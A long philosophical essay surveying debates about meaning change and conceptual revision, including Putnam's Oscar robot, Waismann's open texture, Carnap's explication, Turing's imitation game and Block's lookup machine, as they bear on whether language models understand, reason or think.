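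In *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956), the Oxford philosophers Grice and Strawson accepted that people could give up any statement, but denied that this erases the line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. People can give up a sentence because it turned out to be false, or because its words have come to mean something else. To show that we know the difference, they imagined someone who says, "My neighbor's three-year-old child understands Russell's Theory of Types", a technical theory in logic. We would not believe it, but if the child explained the theory correctly, answered questions on it and criticized it, we would have to admit that it was true. They contrasted this with someone who says that the three-year-old is an adult, and means it literally. We would not know what to expect, and no matter what child he showed us, we would at most come to see what he had meant.

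Grice and Strawson's example uses the word "understands", and a current chatbot will explain the theory of types, answer questions about it and raise objections. Many people who have watched one do this still deny that it understands. They would accept that a child who did the same understood, perhaps because they can't think of any other way a child could do it. Yet the claim that the chatbot understands doesn't baffle them the way the claim that a three-year-old is an adult would. Grice and Strawson allowed that there might be cases, particularly in science, where it is pointless to ask whether a change is conceptual, though they could not name one. The claim that a chatbot understands may be such a case.

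Pigden, in *Two Dogmatists*, objects that people may agree on how to sort statements into two groups even if there is no real difference between the groups. Heck points out in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority* that Quine wanted someone to explain the very notion of a change of meaning. Rudolf Carnap, Quine's main target, suggested finding out what speakers mean by asking what they would say about imaginary cases. David Chalmers has developed this into a test for changes of meaning. For example, before researchers examine the model's internals, Daniel says that a system that only matched words would not understand. The researchers then find that the model only matches words, and Daniel says that it understands. If he is reasoning properly and has learned nothing else relevant, he must now mean something different by "understands".

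Topey (2018), in *Quinean holism, analyticity, and diachronic rational norms*, replies that we don't need a separate category of meaning change to deal with Daniel. People can have good or bad reasons for choosing to use a word differently, just as they can for changing a belief, and we can ask Daniel for his. The test is still useful in practice, because people who write down beforehand what they would say about a result will at least notice if they later say something different.

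### Kinetic energy

According to Shapiro's *Changing the subject* (2018), Putnam thought Quine was wrong to say that there are no analytic statements but right that they play no significant role in science. In "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962), Putnam conceded that "bachelor" has a single criterion. Nothing else of much importance is true of all bachelors and only bachelors, so nothing could give us a reason to stop requiring bachelors to be unmarried. Other words have a cluster of conditions, and people can give up any one of them. In physics, these conditions are largely laws, and Putnam called "energy" a law-cluster concept.

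His example was kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving. In Newton's physics a body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and a physicist of 1900 might well have called that a definition. In Einstein's theory of relativity the formula is mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), where c is the speed of light. Expanded as a series, it begins:

½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The first term is Newton's formula for kinetic energy. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second, the other terms add less than one part in a hundred million. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's value is more than three times Newton's.

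Putnam thought it plain that Einstein was still talking about kinetic energy when he revised its formula, so the old formula could not have been the term's meaning. Kinetic energy still appeared in other laws, such as those governing energy transfer between bodies, and physicists used these to identify it while they corrected the formula. On this account, evidence can overturn what everyone took for a definition, and the concept survives because most of the cluster stays in place. According to Mueller, Putnam concluded more generally from such cases that scientists may treat a statement as a fixed convention in one inquiry and as an assumption that needs evidence in another, without any change in meaning.

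Mental words have clusters too, but hardly any exact laws. People who understand a passage can usually answer questions about it, put it in their own words and spot a misreading. These are rough generalizations, and no theory specifies how much each one counts. The physics case still suggests a standard for revising them. Einstein's formula agrees with Newton's at low speeds, which explains why Newton's worked so well for physicists. A new account of understanding should likewise explain why a comprehension exam works for pupils and where it stops working.

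### What Archimedes meant by gold

Putnam went further in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), where he attacked two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. One was that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state. The other was that a word's meaning settles which things it is true of. If both were correct, a speaker's state of mind would settle what his words apply to, but Putnam argued that it doesn't.

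Archimedes could test gold only in simple ways. Suppose a metal in his day passed all his tests but had a different atomic structure from gold. He would have called it gold, and Putnam held that he would have been mistaken, because by "gold" he meant anything with the same underlying nature as ordinary pieces of gold, whatever that was. The samples around him helped to fix what the word applied to. In later societies, experts to whom other speakers defer also help to fix this. Philosophers call gold a natural kind, a class whose members belong together because of how nature is rather than how people sort things. A surprising test result about a natural kind shows what the concept already covered, without changing the concept.

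This works neatly only when the samples share one underlying nature. Putnam discussed jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different chemical compositions, jadeite and nephrite. People kept calling both of them jade. They could have reserved the name for one, and nothing in their earlier use of the word seems to make that wrong. So the chemical evidence alone didn't settle how to use the word.

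Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, ask what makes a word one that speakers intend to pick out a natural kind, and whose intention counts. The samples for "understands" are people who understand things, and they may share a kind of brain process. If the word picks out that process, a language model doesn't understand, however well it answers, and that would be a discovery. But the word may instead pick out a pattern of information processing that silicon could also carry out. The samples fit both possibilities, because all the people who understand things have brains.

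### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann also used gold as an example but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He imagined chemists finding a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. He thought that our use of the word "gold" doesn't settle whether this substance is gold. He called this feature open texture, and in 1945 he claimed that most empirical concepts have it.

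Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix that for most purposes by agreeing on a height. Nobody can remove open texture in advance, because nobody can list all the cases that might turn up. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that it often becomes apparent when something speakers took for granted stops being true. They borrow an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually raised it. Medicine can now separate the first two roles, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is the "real" mother. Speakers can choose one, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

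On this account, a surprising result gives speakers a choice about how to use a word, rather than showing what the word already covered. Whatever they choose will leave other cases open. This is a natural way to think about language models, which can have some abilities without others that usually accompany them in people, much as medicine made it possible for a child's genetic mother and birth mother to be different women.

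Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. For example, Waismann describes a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, and asks whether it was a cat. We may be unsure because we don't yet know enough about the creature or because the question has no answer, and only the second case is open texture. People who can't tell whether a chatbot understands may be in either position, so they should examine its internal workings before they conclude that the question has no answer.

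Waismann thought that evidence can matter even where usage is settled. The word "simultaneous" had one settled use until Einstein changed it in 1905. If lightning strikes both ends of a moving train at the same moment as measured from the platform, the front strike comes first as measured on the train. So we can't fully answer whether two events are simultaneous without saying relative to what. Waismann insisted that Einstein had not found this out by studying how people use the word. Einstein's theory gave physicists a reason to revise the concept, even for cases that everyone had thought clear.

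Waismann also considered whether "pain" would change its meaning if someone found a way to measure pain. He replied that no precise rules govern the word, so the phrase "the same meaning" is too blurred for the question to have an answer. Quine would have agreed that the phrase is blurred, but Waismann still saw a use for calling a statement analytic. On Shapiro and Roberts's reading, doing so draws attention to something that speakers take for granted in order to understand each other, though they may later decide to stop.

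### Replacing a concept on purpose

Carnap thought people should often make such changes deliberately. He called his method explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its task is "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He set four requirements:

- Similarity: the new concept should be usable in most of the cases where people used the old one, though large differences are allowed.
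- Exactness: explicit rules should govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it should support many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that fruitfulness is a matter of degree and that simplicity comes last, to choose between candidates that do equally well on the other criteria.

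Temperature is an example. An iron railing feels much colder than a wooden bench on a winter morning because iron draws heat from the hand faster, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. If "colder" has to match what people feel, the thermometer is wrong. Physicists go by the thermometer because temperature figures in laws about how gases expand and when liquids boil, and the feeling of cold does not. They gave up some similarity to the everyday concept for much more fruitfulness. Carnap would say that they chose a replacement, with evidence of how useful it would be, not that they discovered what "cold" had always meant.

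P. F. Strawson, who co-wrote the reply to Quine, objected in 1963 that this does nothing for most philosophical problems. Someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart does not want a physiology textbook, and someone puzzled by an everyday concept will not get an answer from rules for using a scientific one. Strawson said that offering such rules is "to change the subject". Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but worse than a special tool for many of them. This comparison gives a reason to make the special tool, but it doesn't show that the tool answers the question someone asked in ordinary words. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2017) argues that the full objection survives philosophers' replies.

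Conceptual engineering, the deliberate redesign of concepts, faces the same charge. Its supporters want to improve concepts as well as analyse them, often morally important ones such as gender and race. Stokhof asks who has the authority to say which concepts are better, and how anyone would persuade other people to adopt them. *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) goes further and rejects the comparison with engineering. It argues that a concept exists only in people's continuing practice of using, teaching and disputing it, so nobody can repair it separately from that practice. If so, a philosopher or an AI laboratory that proposes a new sense of "reasoning" is only one more participant in the argument about the word.

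A common reply to the charge of changing the subject is that a concept survives revision if it keeps its function. Michael Prinzing defended this view in "The Revisionist's Rubric" (2018). Ball's *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change* gives the example of same-sex marriage, whose opponents often accused its supporters of redefining "marriage", as if they were now talking about something else. If the concept's function is to mark couples whose commitment to each other the law should recognise, it keeps that function when same-sex couples are included. Someone who thinks its function is to regulate how couples raise their biological children will disagree. The dispute is then about what the concept is for, which people can at least discuss.

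We use "understands" to predict how well a person will cope with a new problem, to decide whose explanation to trust, and to give pupils credit for their work. A revised concept could still serve the first purpose but no longer serve the last. We can use Prinzing's test to decide whether it would be the same concept only if we can say which purpose matters most, and people who disagree about language models may disagree about that too.

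### Do fruit flies make decisions?

The philosopher Carrie Figdor applies a view close to Putnam's to mental words. Biologists write that plants choose where to grow, that bacteria communicate and that neurons expect rewards. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor argues that such claims are literally true, though Bennett and Hacker would call some of them nonsense and many other people would call them metaphors. Her best evidence is cases where scientists built a mathematical model of a human or animal ability and then found that it also fitted something much less like us.

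One is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for quick choices between two options. A person who has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right takes in noisy evidence, and a running total drifts towards one of two boundaries. When it reaches one, the person answers. If the total starts halfway between boundaries at +a and −a, drifts towards the correct one at an average rate v, and has noise of size s, then the probability of a correct answer is:

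1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

When there is no evidence, v is zero and the person is right half the time. Weaker evidence makes answers slower and less accurate. Moving the boundaries further apart makes them slower and more accurate. The model predicts the distribution of response times as well as the proportion of right answers, so its predictions could easily have been wrong.

In 2014 researchers at Oxford applied it to fruit flies. They trained flies to avoid an odour at one strength, then let them choose between two strengths of it in a narrow chamber. The flies took longer and made more mistakes when the two strengths were close, much as people do with faint dots. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took even longer over the hard choices. For neurons, Figdor points to a model of learning in which the learner compares the reward it gets, plus the reward it now expects, with what it expected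 a moment before. Certain cells in a monkey's brain fire at rates that track this difference. At first they respond to unexpected juice. After training, they respond instead to the signal that comes before the juice, and their firing drops if the juice doesn't arrive.

Figdor concludes that "decide" refers to the same thing in people and in flies, and that scientists are learning from the models what that thing is. On her view, we have used human beings as the standard for these words only because we knew our own case first, and people now have to revise their idea of deciding to fit the evidence. She rejects the suggestion that biologists have merely given "decide" a technical sense, as physicists did with "work". Biologists did not introduce it as a new term, and when they compare flies with people they assume that they are comparing the same thing in both.

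An obvious objection is that the same equation can fit very different things. The mathematics of drift and diffusion came from physics, where it describes a speck of dust in a moving liquid. A speck that drifts down a channel until it touches one wall or the other fits the equation, but nobody thinks that it decides. Figdor's defenders can answer that biologists don't rely on the equation alone. Flies pick up information, learn from it and act on it, and the speck does none of these things. That seems right, but then much of the argument depends on similarities that were there before the model, and someone still has to say which of them matter.

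The model also leaves out a lot. It fits choices that take about a second, but it is less clear how it applies to a woman who spends a month deciding whether to leave her job, weighs reasons she could explain to a friend, and may later have to answer for the result. Perhaps she and the fly share one component of deciding. Figdor replies that calling the fly's version thin or partial keeps the human one as the standard, which is the assumption she questions. Her critics can say that the word got its meaning from the human case, and that this gives the human case some authority.

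It would help to know which features of a mental concept each side could give up and still be talking about the same thing. Figdor would still speak of decisions without deliberation or the ability to give reasons. A critic who thinks this goes too far should say which of these a decision needs, and give a better reason than that people have always had it. Most people would probably agree that understanding doesn't require the feeling of understanding, since pupils often have that feeling when they are wrong. Ruth thinks understanding requires being able to cope with a reworded question, but Daniel doesn't. Others would insist that nobody understands the word "coffee" without some contact with coffee. A shared equation can't settle which features are essential, and neither can a set of samples until somebody says in what respect other things must resemble them.

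## Discovery, decision and how people now speak

Putnam held that doctors discovered who really had polio, but in *Robots* (1964) he argued that neither the facts nor the English language settles whether a very humanlike robot has a mind. People would have to decide, and until they did, the question would have no answer. If the same is true of language models, the way people already talk about them may be part of the decision.

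### Oscar

Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws describe both. The simplest and most revealing account of each one's behaviour uses the same states, such as beliefs and preferences, and relates them in the same ways to each other, to perception and to action. Isomorphic beings can still behave differently, just as two people who obey the same laws can, and they can be made of different materials. If a human brain is a network of neurons with a certain program, a similar network of electronic switches would be isomorphic to it.

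When Oscar looks at a tomato, it goes into a state that does for it what a sensation of red does for people. Putnam called this state a "sensation", in quotation marks, and asked whether we should drop them. He phrased this as whether Oscar is conscious, but he used "conscious" broadly, to cover thoughts and attitudes as well as feelings.

Putnam began with arguments that the robot Oscar could not be conscious. According to one, a robot plays back behaviour as a gramophone record plays music, so anyone who laughs at its jokes is enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam replied that an isomorphic robot can learn. If it grew up among people and one day made up a joke, the programmer would have invented a system that could make up jokes, but not the joke itself. Another was that a robot has no character of its own, because someone could always reprogram it. Putnam answered that surgeons might one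 day reprogram a criminal's brain. The man would not become a monster if he could still learn and change, and Oscar could be reprogrammed only to the same extent as the man.

Both arguments rest on the premises that robots are artefacts and that somebody planned what they do. People happen not to be like this. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had built us and foreseen every word we say, the same arguments would prove that we had never been conscious.

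The arguments in Oscar's favour also failed. Identifying a sensation of red with a brain process doesn't help, because Oscar may have no brain processes. One could say instead that the sensation is either the human process or whatever corresponds to it in Oscar, but Putnam found no basis in the theory for choosing between this claim and the first. Other philosophers held that words like "angry" get their whole meaning from an unspoken theory of human behaviour, which includes truths such as "insults provoke anger". Since the theory also fits Oscar, the words would apply to Oscar in the same sense. Putnam objected that "I am in pain" would then be partly a hypothesis about how people work. A man could then sensibly say that he thought he was in severe pain but wasn't sure, because the theory might be false.

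### Whether only living things qualify

Putnam took one argument against Oscar more seriously. The philosopher Paul Ziff had claimed in 1959 that robots cannot have feelings because they are not alive. In the version Ziff gave Putnam in conversation, something growing in a garden looks like a flower but has gears and vacuum tubes inside. We would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this argument, structure rather than behaviour determines whether a thing is alive, and only living things can be conscious.

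Putnam replied that plants hardly do anything, so we naturally judge them by their structure. For something that acts like a human being, the organisation of its behaviour should count for much more. He imagined two androids with the same psychology, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. Under Ziff's rule, only the soft one could be conscious. Putnam doubted that the meaning of "alive" commits English speakers to this. He added that science fiction readers easily imagine robots in love, which they could not do if a living robot were a contradiction, like a married bachelor.

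Douglas Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, defended Ziff's conclusion in a way that Putnam's reply doesn't fully answer. Long argued that behaviour reveals a mind only when it comes from the creature's own needs and interests. We can see a struggling fly as trying to escape because we know something about what flies need and avoid. A Mars probe, by contrast, looks for features that interest its makers. A robot can scream and run from a pit bull, but Long saw no point in the display if the robot cannot suffer or die. He accepted that a human being grown from synthesised cells would have a mind, so he did not object to artificial origins as such.

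The philosopher William Lycan had replied to an earlier version of this argument that a purpose still counts as one wherever it came from. He also described Henrietta, whose surgeons replace all her diseased neurons with microchips, one at a time. She still talks, judges and writes poetry as well as she did before. Long found it hard to say when she would stop being an organism. But he thought that if the surgeons also replaced the rest of her body, the result would be an android, and whatever it said about wanting food or friends would no longer be true.

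That is more convincing for hunger than for reasoning. Ziff had written that robots may calculate but will not literally reason, and on this view the rebuilt Henrietta cannot reason either. Yet she could presumably still find the mistake in a proof and explain it to a student. Someone who doubts she feels hungry may well think she follows the proof. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, share Ziff's doubts about feeling machines but deny that the concept of a mind requires life. They point out that nearly everything known to fly before the first aeroplane took off in 1903 was alive, yet life was not a condition of flying.

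### The robots' own ROBOTS

Putnam also rejected the view that Oscar either is or isn't conscious but nobody can ever find out which. He imagined robots like Oscar building machines of their own, which he called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows how the ROBOTS work and which psychological laws they obey, but still wonders whether they are conscious. The philosopher can picture what it would be like to be a ROBOT, and concludes that there is a fact about their consciousness that he will never know.

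Putnam thought that we, as onlookers, would see no reason to believe in such a fact. The robot philosopher's question is grammatical and he can imagine answers to it, but he already knows everything he could reasonably ask about the ROBOTS. Putnam held that we are in the same position with Oscar, so whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community. If we refuse, nothing counts as a robot's being conscious, but if we accept them, we can find out whether a particular robot is conscious or unconscious much as we find out about each other.

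According to Putnam, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false until we decide. He compared it to "The present King of France is bald", which we understand even though, as usually interpreted, it has no truth value while France has no king. He preferred to extend the concept to robots, because excluding them for having hard body parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. But he said his purpose was to find out what our concepts are, not to improve them.

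One objection is that if Oscar is in agony, our decision cannot change that. Anyone who finds this compelling will think the robot philosopher asked a good question about the ROBOTS and Putnam was wrong to dismiss it. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether Oscar understands a contract. Suppose we know what Oscar would say about every clause, what mistakes it would make and how it arrives at its answers. Unless understanding requires conscious experience, it is hard to think of a hidden fact that would show that Oscar does not understand the contract.

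Arguably nothing is left to decide, because Oscar passes every ordinary test for understanding a contract. But people have only applied those tests to each other, and the word "understand" may have open texture here. Either way, Putnam's choice between admitting robots and excluding them is too coarse, because we could say that a machine understands contracts and still deny that it can be in pain. McLaughlin and Rose suggest a reason to treat the two differently, which is that material composition might matter to feeling in a way it doesn't to intelligence.

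### What Oscar has and a language model may lack

Putnam could stipulate that Oscar is isomorphic to a human being, but researchers have to find out how far this is true of a language model. They need to know how the model would respond across a very wide range of conditions, because similar behaviour isn't enough to establish isomorphism. Rewording the exam lowered the score of the model that Ruth and Daniel argued about, but not people's scores. So the model and the people were following different laws, and this is a discovery however anyone uses "understands".

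Real errors are harder to interpret. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss models' trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. They compare this to a limitation of perception, so the error is weak evidence about whether the model can count. Other mistakes look more human. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often say two, although the ark was Noah's. Early or smaller models often gave the same answer. This could be because they process the question in a similar way, or because they were trained on text by people who had made the mistake.

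Results like these help show where a model resembles Oscar and where it doesn't, and they can affect what it would be reasonable to decide. Putnam's comparison with skin colour applies only to a robot whose psychology is the same as ours, so excluding a model because it loses track of a passage when the wording changes is not discrimination against silicon. Long would want to know whether anything inside the model amounts to an interest of its own, and research on its mechanisms might bear on that. But even if Ruth and Daniel had complete results and knew everything about the system, they would still disagree about the word, as in the case Putnam started with.

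### Turing's prediction about words

People rarely make such decisions all at once, and the mathematician Alan Turing expected usage to shift gradually. In the 1950 paper that introduced his imitation game, he called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion. He then predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He expected both educated opinion and the use of words to change, but didn't say how much each would contribute.

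The date was too early. In 2003 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in an encyclopaedia article that by the late twentieth century computer-controlled machines could think and remember. McLaughlin and Rose, writing in about 2017, flatly contradicted him and were pleased that a later version of the article omitted the claim. Language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 split about evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language, so anyone who told a colleague that it could had about an even chance of being contradicted. The survey is now dated because it was done before the release of ChatGPT, and the respondents were judging what such models could do in principle.

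McLaughlin and Rose also asked members of the public about machines and feelings. They described a company that makes robots indistinguishable in looks and behaviour from newborn babies, koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps. Participants read about a robot and its living counterpart in the same situation, such as both being stung by a bee, and rated on a six-point scale whether each felt pain. They also answered questions about itches, warmth and pressure. The 81 participants who remained after the researchers excluded people who failed comprehension questions were much more willing to attribute sensations to the living things than to the robots. Setting aside variation due to the other factors in the design, the difference between robot and organism accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in ratings. More participants attributed the sensations to a Venus flytrap than to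 the robot baby.

A second study, with 170 participants, added a short test of whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind easily. Those who got everything right on it tended to be even less willing to ascribe feelings to the robots, so the reluctance doesn't look like a thoughtless first reaction. But everyone rated the robot and the organism side by side, which invites people to look for a difference. The robots also did not speak, and the questions were about sensations, so the same people might have answered quite differently if asked whether a machine had understood a letter.

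Researchers and companies routinely use mental words for language models. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives many examples. A well-known 2022 paper on chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer) leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning, but its title says the method elicits reasoning. Some newer models have an "enable thinking" setting, which makes them write more of this text. Google describes its AI agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory".

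LaCroix and colleagues also observe that people can usually say language models "hallucinate", meaning that they make things up, without having to explain themselves, while anyone who denies it has to explain what they mean. This closely fits Turing's wording, since contradiction has become unusual, at least for that word. "Understands" has not reached that point, since researchers and philosophers still publish papers denying that language models understand.

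None of this is a decision of the kind Putnam had in mind. The philosopher Rogers Albritton, who replied to him at the same symposium, said that if a robot talked incessantly we might "helplessly" accept it as a member of our linguistic community, whatever that amounted to. Many chatbot users may be doing this when they say "it understood me" because it is the natural thing to say, without ever having considered what would make it true. We could not learn what they meant by counting such remarks in a survey.

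### Taking people at their word

Grzankowski and colleagues nevertheless think that widespread talk of language models having mental states is evidence about what our mental concepts mean, though further findings could overturn it. They call this view modest inflationism. They compare the word "plant". Biologists may persuade people that kelp is not a plant, but ordinary usage still helps to show which group the word refers to. The group of all green plants is a better candidate than either of two narrower groups, which would leave out much of what people call plants. Similarly, anyone whose theory of belief implies that no chatbot has beliefs needs to explain why so many people talk as if chatbots had them.

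Modest inflationism applies mainly to mental states that require little of whatever has them. Grzankowski and colleagues include knowledge, belief and desire, and are more cautious about consciousness. They take their account of belief from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it as true and has the usual effects of a belief on one's other states and actions. If a language model has such states, it has at least "F-beliefs". They admit that human beliefs may involve more than Fodor's account covers. A critic could then say that F-beliefs count as beliefs only by stipulation. They reply that F-beliefs are a real but leaner kind of mental state. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a state that lean is still mental.

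People have called roses and oaks plants for centuries, so their usage is good evidence of what "plant" has long meant. But people have only recently started saying that chatbots understand. That might be because "understands" covered such systems all along, or because people now use the word differently, and we can't tell which from how often they say it. It is also unclear how literally to take such talk. Grzankowski and colleagues recommend a literal reading unless someone offers a better one, but they know of no systematic study of what scientists mean when they talk this way.

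Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that the loose use of "assertion" is harmless but groups together things that work differently. Other philosophers have asked why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words, even though travellers learn that the flight is late in both cases. Almotahari accepts calling both announcements assertions in everyday talk, just as people call both jadeite and nephrite jade. He reserves the technical sense of the word for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which the speaker cooperates with the listener.

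His argument that language models can't do this runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has respect for the listener, in the sense of being disposed to take the listener's goals in the conversation properly into account.
2. Anyone who receives such respect in a joint activity owes it in return.
3. Nobody owes it to a present-day language model.
4. So present-day models do not have it, and cannot cooperate in conversation.

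The evidence for the third step is that walking away from a person mid-sentence calls for an apology, but closing a browser tab while a chatbot is answering does not. Almotahari also doubts that the models know what sentences mean. Someone who understands "winning" in chess knows how to use the idea to choose moves. Likewise, someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true should know how to use that idea to get things right for a listener. Almotahari asks how a model could know what the sentence means if it lacks the respect this takes.

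This makes knowing the meaning of a sentence depend partly on moral standing, and many people will find that connection too strong. A liar who despises his listeners can still understand English. Almotahari can reply that liars know how cooperative speech works and exploit it, but then it is unclear why a system could not learn how it works without being owed any respect. Another problem is that the closed tab shows how people regard chatbots now, and Putnam would say that we should expect this attitude before anybody has admitted them to the linguistic community. Almotahari reports that some people do feel pressure to be polite to chatbots, and compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game although they know it isn't real. The comparison may be right, but it assumes that we should trust the attitude people show when they close the tab over the one they show when they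 feel they should be polite.

### Words that sell and words that predict

Almotahari separates two senses of a word to prevent confusion between them. LaCroix and colleagues think much of the AI industry profits from such confusion, because it helps attract readers, customers and investors. They coin the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a familiar word that also has a narrow technical definition. The word suggests its everyday meaning to the public, but the speaker can appeal to the technical definition if anyone objects. For instance, a company can advertise a model that reasons, then tell critics that "reasoning" only meant writing out intermediate steps.

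On this account, glosslighting requires only that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that the people who use the word benefit from it, not that anyone intends to mislead. LaCroix and colleagues contrast it with Carnap's explication because glosslighting relies on the word's old and new meanings at the same time.

If LaCroix and colleagues are right, common talk is weaker evidence about concepts, because people who say that a chatbot is "thinking" may only be repeating a label on the screen. However, their evidence is mainly examples of terms, product descriptions and headlines. These show that the ambiguity exists and who could gain from it, but not how many readers it misleads. They also assume that the everyday meaning does not apply to the models, which some of their opponents would deny for "reasoning". In the 1970s, when programmers were giving parts of their programs names like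 UNDERSTAND, the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested a way to avoid this assumption. He advised them to use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that the part did some understanding.

McDermott's advice would also deprive people of a quick way to say what they expect of a system. In *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, Queloz views this way of speaking more favourably, as metaphor through which people adapt ways of thinking about biological minds to artificial ones. When we say that a model understands a contract, we carry over some of the inferences the lawyer draws about a colleague who understands contracts. Researchers can check which of these inferences hold, partly by examining the model's mechanisms. With use, such a metaphor may become an ordinary sense of the word.

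Long also allows for figurative uses. In his example, children say that a doll is in pain, and it is then appropriate to pretend to give it aspirin, but not to give it any. An office manager who says that a model understood a customer's letter may send the reply it drafted. She is relying on at least some of the inferences people ordinarily draw from "understood", and if they fail, the customer gets the wrong answer. Her remark is therefore much easier to test than the child's, whether or not one calls it a metaphor.

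Experiments therefore have a larger role in the metaphor account than in the others. Researchers can tell the manager that the model copes with new wording but often misses sarcasm without first settling whether it "really" understands, and she can change what she relies on it for. But we also have to judge which inferences matter. Ruth would not call the manager's remark apt unless the model coped with rewording, while Daniel would settle for less. Some inferences also go beyond prediction. For example, we can't tell from a description of a model's mechanisms whether to give it credit for understanding a poem, as we would a pupil.

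## Whether behaviour can be enough

The office manager judges the model by its replies, without looking at its mechanisms, and teachers mostly judge pupils the same way. Some philosophers think the right kind of behaviour would be enough to show that a machine thinks or understands. Others think behaviour could only be evidence, because very different processes can produce the same answers.

### The imitation game

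Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

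Turing called success in the game a criterion for thinking, but he accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. He said this possibility need not trouble us if a machine did play well. Readers have usually taken him to mean that passing is sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

Turing defended this against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, if this view is taken to its extreme, we could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral exam, which tests whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his example, the examiner suggests comparing someone to a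 winter's day instead of a summer's day. The machine answers that nobody wants that comparison, and when the examiner brings up Christmas, it explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such a machine as an easy contrivance, like a recording of someone reading a poem.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. But our evidence about other people goes beyond their behaviour, because they have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. The same conversation may therefore be weaker evidence when we have it with a machine.

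*Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test* (Beran, 2014) distinguishes two ways to read the Turing test: as a question about whether our word "thinking" applies to machines, or as a practical procedure for picking out the machines that think. Beran compares the procedure to a test for a disease that has no early symptoms. Doctors can check such a test later by seeing who falls ill, but nobody has an independent way to check which machines think. Beran also objects to relying on a single criterion, which was the difficulty with Malcolm's account of dreams.

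### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block first tried to improve Turing's criterion and then argued that even the improved version fails. The original criterion's obvious weakness is that it relies on a judge, who may be too easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical.

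Block therefore left out the judge. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a sensible reply without mentioning intelligence. He then considered the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He wrote "capacity" so that the definition would include paralysed people and clever people who pretend to be stupid.

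His counterexample starts from the fact that only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Imagine that a team of programmers lists every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. Block then argued as follows:

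1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. It only looks up sentences that its programmers thought of, so it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how the replies come about.

Nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator had 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible conversations after 30 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But its size means that a real machine that talks sensibly about anything for an hour can't be doing it by looking up whole conversations. So we can accept Block's conclusion and still treat a long, searching conversation as strong evidence of intelligence.

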